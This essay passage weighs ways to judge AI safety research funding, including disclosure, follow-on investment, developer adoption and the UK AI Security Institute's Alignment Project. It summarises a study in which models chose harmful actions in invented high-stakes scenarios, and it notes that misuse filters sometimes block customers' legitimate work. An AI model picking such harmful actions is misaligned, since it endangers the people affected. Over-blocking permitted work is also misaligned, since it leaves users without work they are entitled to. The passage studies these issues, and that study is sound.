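Documented production use is closest to what a safety funder wants to know, but the developer chooses what to disclose. Anthropic appears often in the table partly because it publishes long reports on its models' risks. If a system card doesn't mention a method, the developer may not use it, may consider it too minor to list, or may not want competitors and attackers to know about it. Developers also tend to disclose only whether they use a method, without saying whether it made much difference.

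Compulsory reporting would help only if someone checked the reports. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that ARPA-E had not checked its grantees' reports.

Counterfactual adoption would be the best of the six measures if anyone could observe it. The estimates for AI are based on participants' guesses and on how many other people were close to the same idea. Myers and Lanahan could use windfalls from state governments, but AI safety has no obvious equivalent. A survey like the one from 1994 might be more practical. Someone could ask research managers at the frontier developers which outside methods they use and what they would have done without them. With so few companies, averages wouldn't mean much, but each answer would cover a large part of the industry. The managers would presumably want their answers kept confidential.

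### The case for counting money

Follow-on funding has an advantage over every other measure because investors lose money if they are wrong about a company, whereas people give up nothing to cite a paper or download code.

A low figure for money can also be a useful warning. Downloads and stars would have made Inspect Evals look healthier than it was when its maintainers were short of money. For anything that needs upkeep, money may be a good predictor of whether people can still use it in three years, even if it is a poor measure of how many use it now.

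Some safety work is also a product. A company that monitors other companies' AI agents needs engineers, security, customer support and somewhere to run its software before it has much revenue. Judgment Labs raised venture capital for this kind of business. If a start-up like that can't find investors, its customers probably don't want the product enough, or it costs too much to provide.

### Why a copied method earns nothing

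The argument for counting money works much less well for a training method. Suppose a start-up publishes a paper showing that its method works, then offers the method to six frontier developers. Each developer could have two engineers rebuild it from the paper in a month, at a cost of perhaps $100,000. No developer would then pay much more than that, even if the method were worth $100 million to it, so the start-up could expect a one-time total of about $600,000. The price depends on the cost of copying, and copying DPO took only an afternoon's programming.

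Investors would be right to avoid such a company, and a funder could learn nothing about the method's value from their decision. The start-up could keep the method secret instead, but then it would have trouble convincing customers that it worked, and nobody else would benefit. It could also apply for a patent, as a drug company would, but a patent is harder to enforce when the infringement happens inside a private training run that outsiders can't examine.

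Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern, who helped evaluate US research grants to small firms for more than a decade, have reached a similar view about other fields. They warned in Issues in Science and Technology in 2026 that a narrow focus on venture capital could undervalue energy and defense projects, which private investors often avoid because they take a long time, need a lot of capital or serve a specific public mission.

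The agencies they studied can report more than one kind of success. Firms with small-business research awards from the Defense Department later received more than $4 in other funding from the department for every dollar of the awards. About a third of the firms with awards from the National Institutes of Health later received a trademark or Food and Drug Administration clearance to sell a drug or device. Both figures are closer to measuring use than private investment is, because they show that a military buyer wanted the work or that a medical product was ready for sale. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is a developer putting a method into production.

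AI developers show that they value a safety method by spending their own money on it, as Google did when it assigned staff to probes. The number of staff adapting an outside method would be a good measure of how much a company values it. Companies rarely publish that number, but author lists and acknowledgments give a rough idea.

### Did demand decide anyway?

A defender of market measures could accept all of this and still object that developers adopted these methods because they improved products or cost almost nothing. Demand would then have decided what spread, as in any market, except that nobody paid for the methods.

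Most of the evidence fits this objection. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers, DPO and inoculation prompting were easy to try, and Anthropic kept working on its misuse filters until they cost little to run.

Safety researchers know this and now design for it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied whether stories about AI in a model's original training text affect how the model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave one of them extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems act well in high-stakes situations. Given a choice between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented scenarios, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9 percent of the time. After the same post-training, including DPO, and with a prompt that asked for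 good behavior, the rates were 34 and 9 percent.

Much of the paper's case to developers is that they would lose little ability and have to change little in training. Tice and colleagues report a loss of at most 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. They add that developers can get most of the benefit by using the documents only in the last tenth of the original training, and probably don't have to change anything else. Researchers wouldn't stress this if they expected developers to adopt safety methods whatever the drawbacks. If leading developers accepted a loss of 4 points for the sake of safety, that would be much better evidence against the objection than anything about DPO.

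Customer demand is a weaker explanation for misuse filters, because they sometimes block paying customers' legitimate work, which no customer asks for. The demand came from elsewhere, perhaps from worries about regulators, bad publicity or the harm from misuse. Probes made the filters cheap to run, but a company that cared only about sales would still have had little reason to filter most of this traffic.

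Timing also limits what demand can explain, because the first papers on linear probes and modern RLHF appeared years before ChatGPT. The 1994 survey of manufacturers showed a similar pattern. According to INFORMS, 90 percent of them named customers as a source of new projects, and university and government research was rarely the most important outside source of ideas. But that research helped companies finish projects about as often as it suggested new ones. Customers chose the problem, and some of the research needed to solve it already existed, so a funder who waited for demand before paying for that research would have been too late.

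Even if the objection is entirely right, it doesn't make follow-on funding a better measure, because the demand produced no revenue for the inventors. It is a stronger argument against adoption as a measure of *safety*. If developers take up whatever is cheap or improves the product, a funder who rewards adoption will favor research that suits the developers' commercial interests. A method that prevented a catastrophe but made models 10 percent worse might score zero on both adoption and follow-on funding.

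The seven cases are also a selected sample, because all of them are methods that spread. Most of the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues counted have no known connection to a commercial model. Nobody has followed a random sample of safety papers to see how many reached production, or whether those that attracted money reached it more often. The cases can therefore show that measuring adoption by follow-on funding misses some widely used research, but not how often.

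### How one safety funder judges success

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

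The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five tests for a proposal: whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. The "actionable" test comes closest to measuring adoption. For this test, applicants should describe how they will share their findings or how people could apply them, and consider what industry or regulators need. After the award, the institute pays monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports. At the end, its staff check a final report to see whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes.

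The guidance measures only whether researchers did what they promised, since it sets no target for private investment and describes no later check on whether a developer used the results. That is easier to verify than adoption, and perhaps all a funder can reasonably ask when the grant ends. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee behind the National Academies' 2017 assessment that agencies seeking transformational innovations have "no viable metrics for judging success".

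The Alignment Project advertises a route to venture capital, but the announcement of its first 60 grants mentions no venture investments. The three projects described there come from a nonprofit, a group of economists, and researchers at Stanford. The UK government's launch announcement had listed investment from private funders alongside grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. For-profit companies are eligible, subject to extra terms, and the fund's backers include an investment firm, Sympatico Ventures. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* still lists venture capital among the benefits, although applications are closed and the institute considers a similar program unlikely in 2026.

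Venture capital would suit a grantee with a monitoring service to sell. It would do little for the economists, who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, because anyone will be able to read their work if it succeeds.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support the fund, so some private money arrives before the research. A follow-on count would leave out this money, even though it comes from companies that could use the results.

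The institute also turned down about 40 shortlisted proposals, which could serve as a rough comparison group. In a few years, it could check whether developers had used more of the work it funded than of the work it turned down. The National Academies compared ARPA-E's funded and rejected applicants in much the same way. With about 100 projects, only a large difference would show up, and some of the rejected teams will have found money elsewhere.
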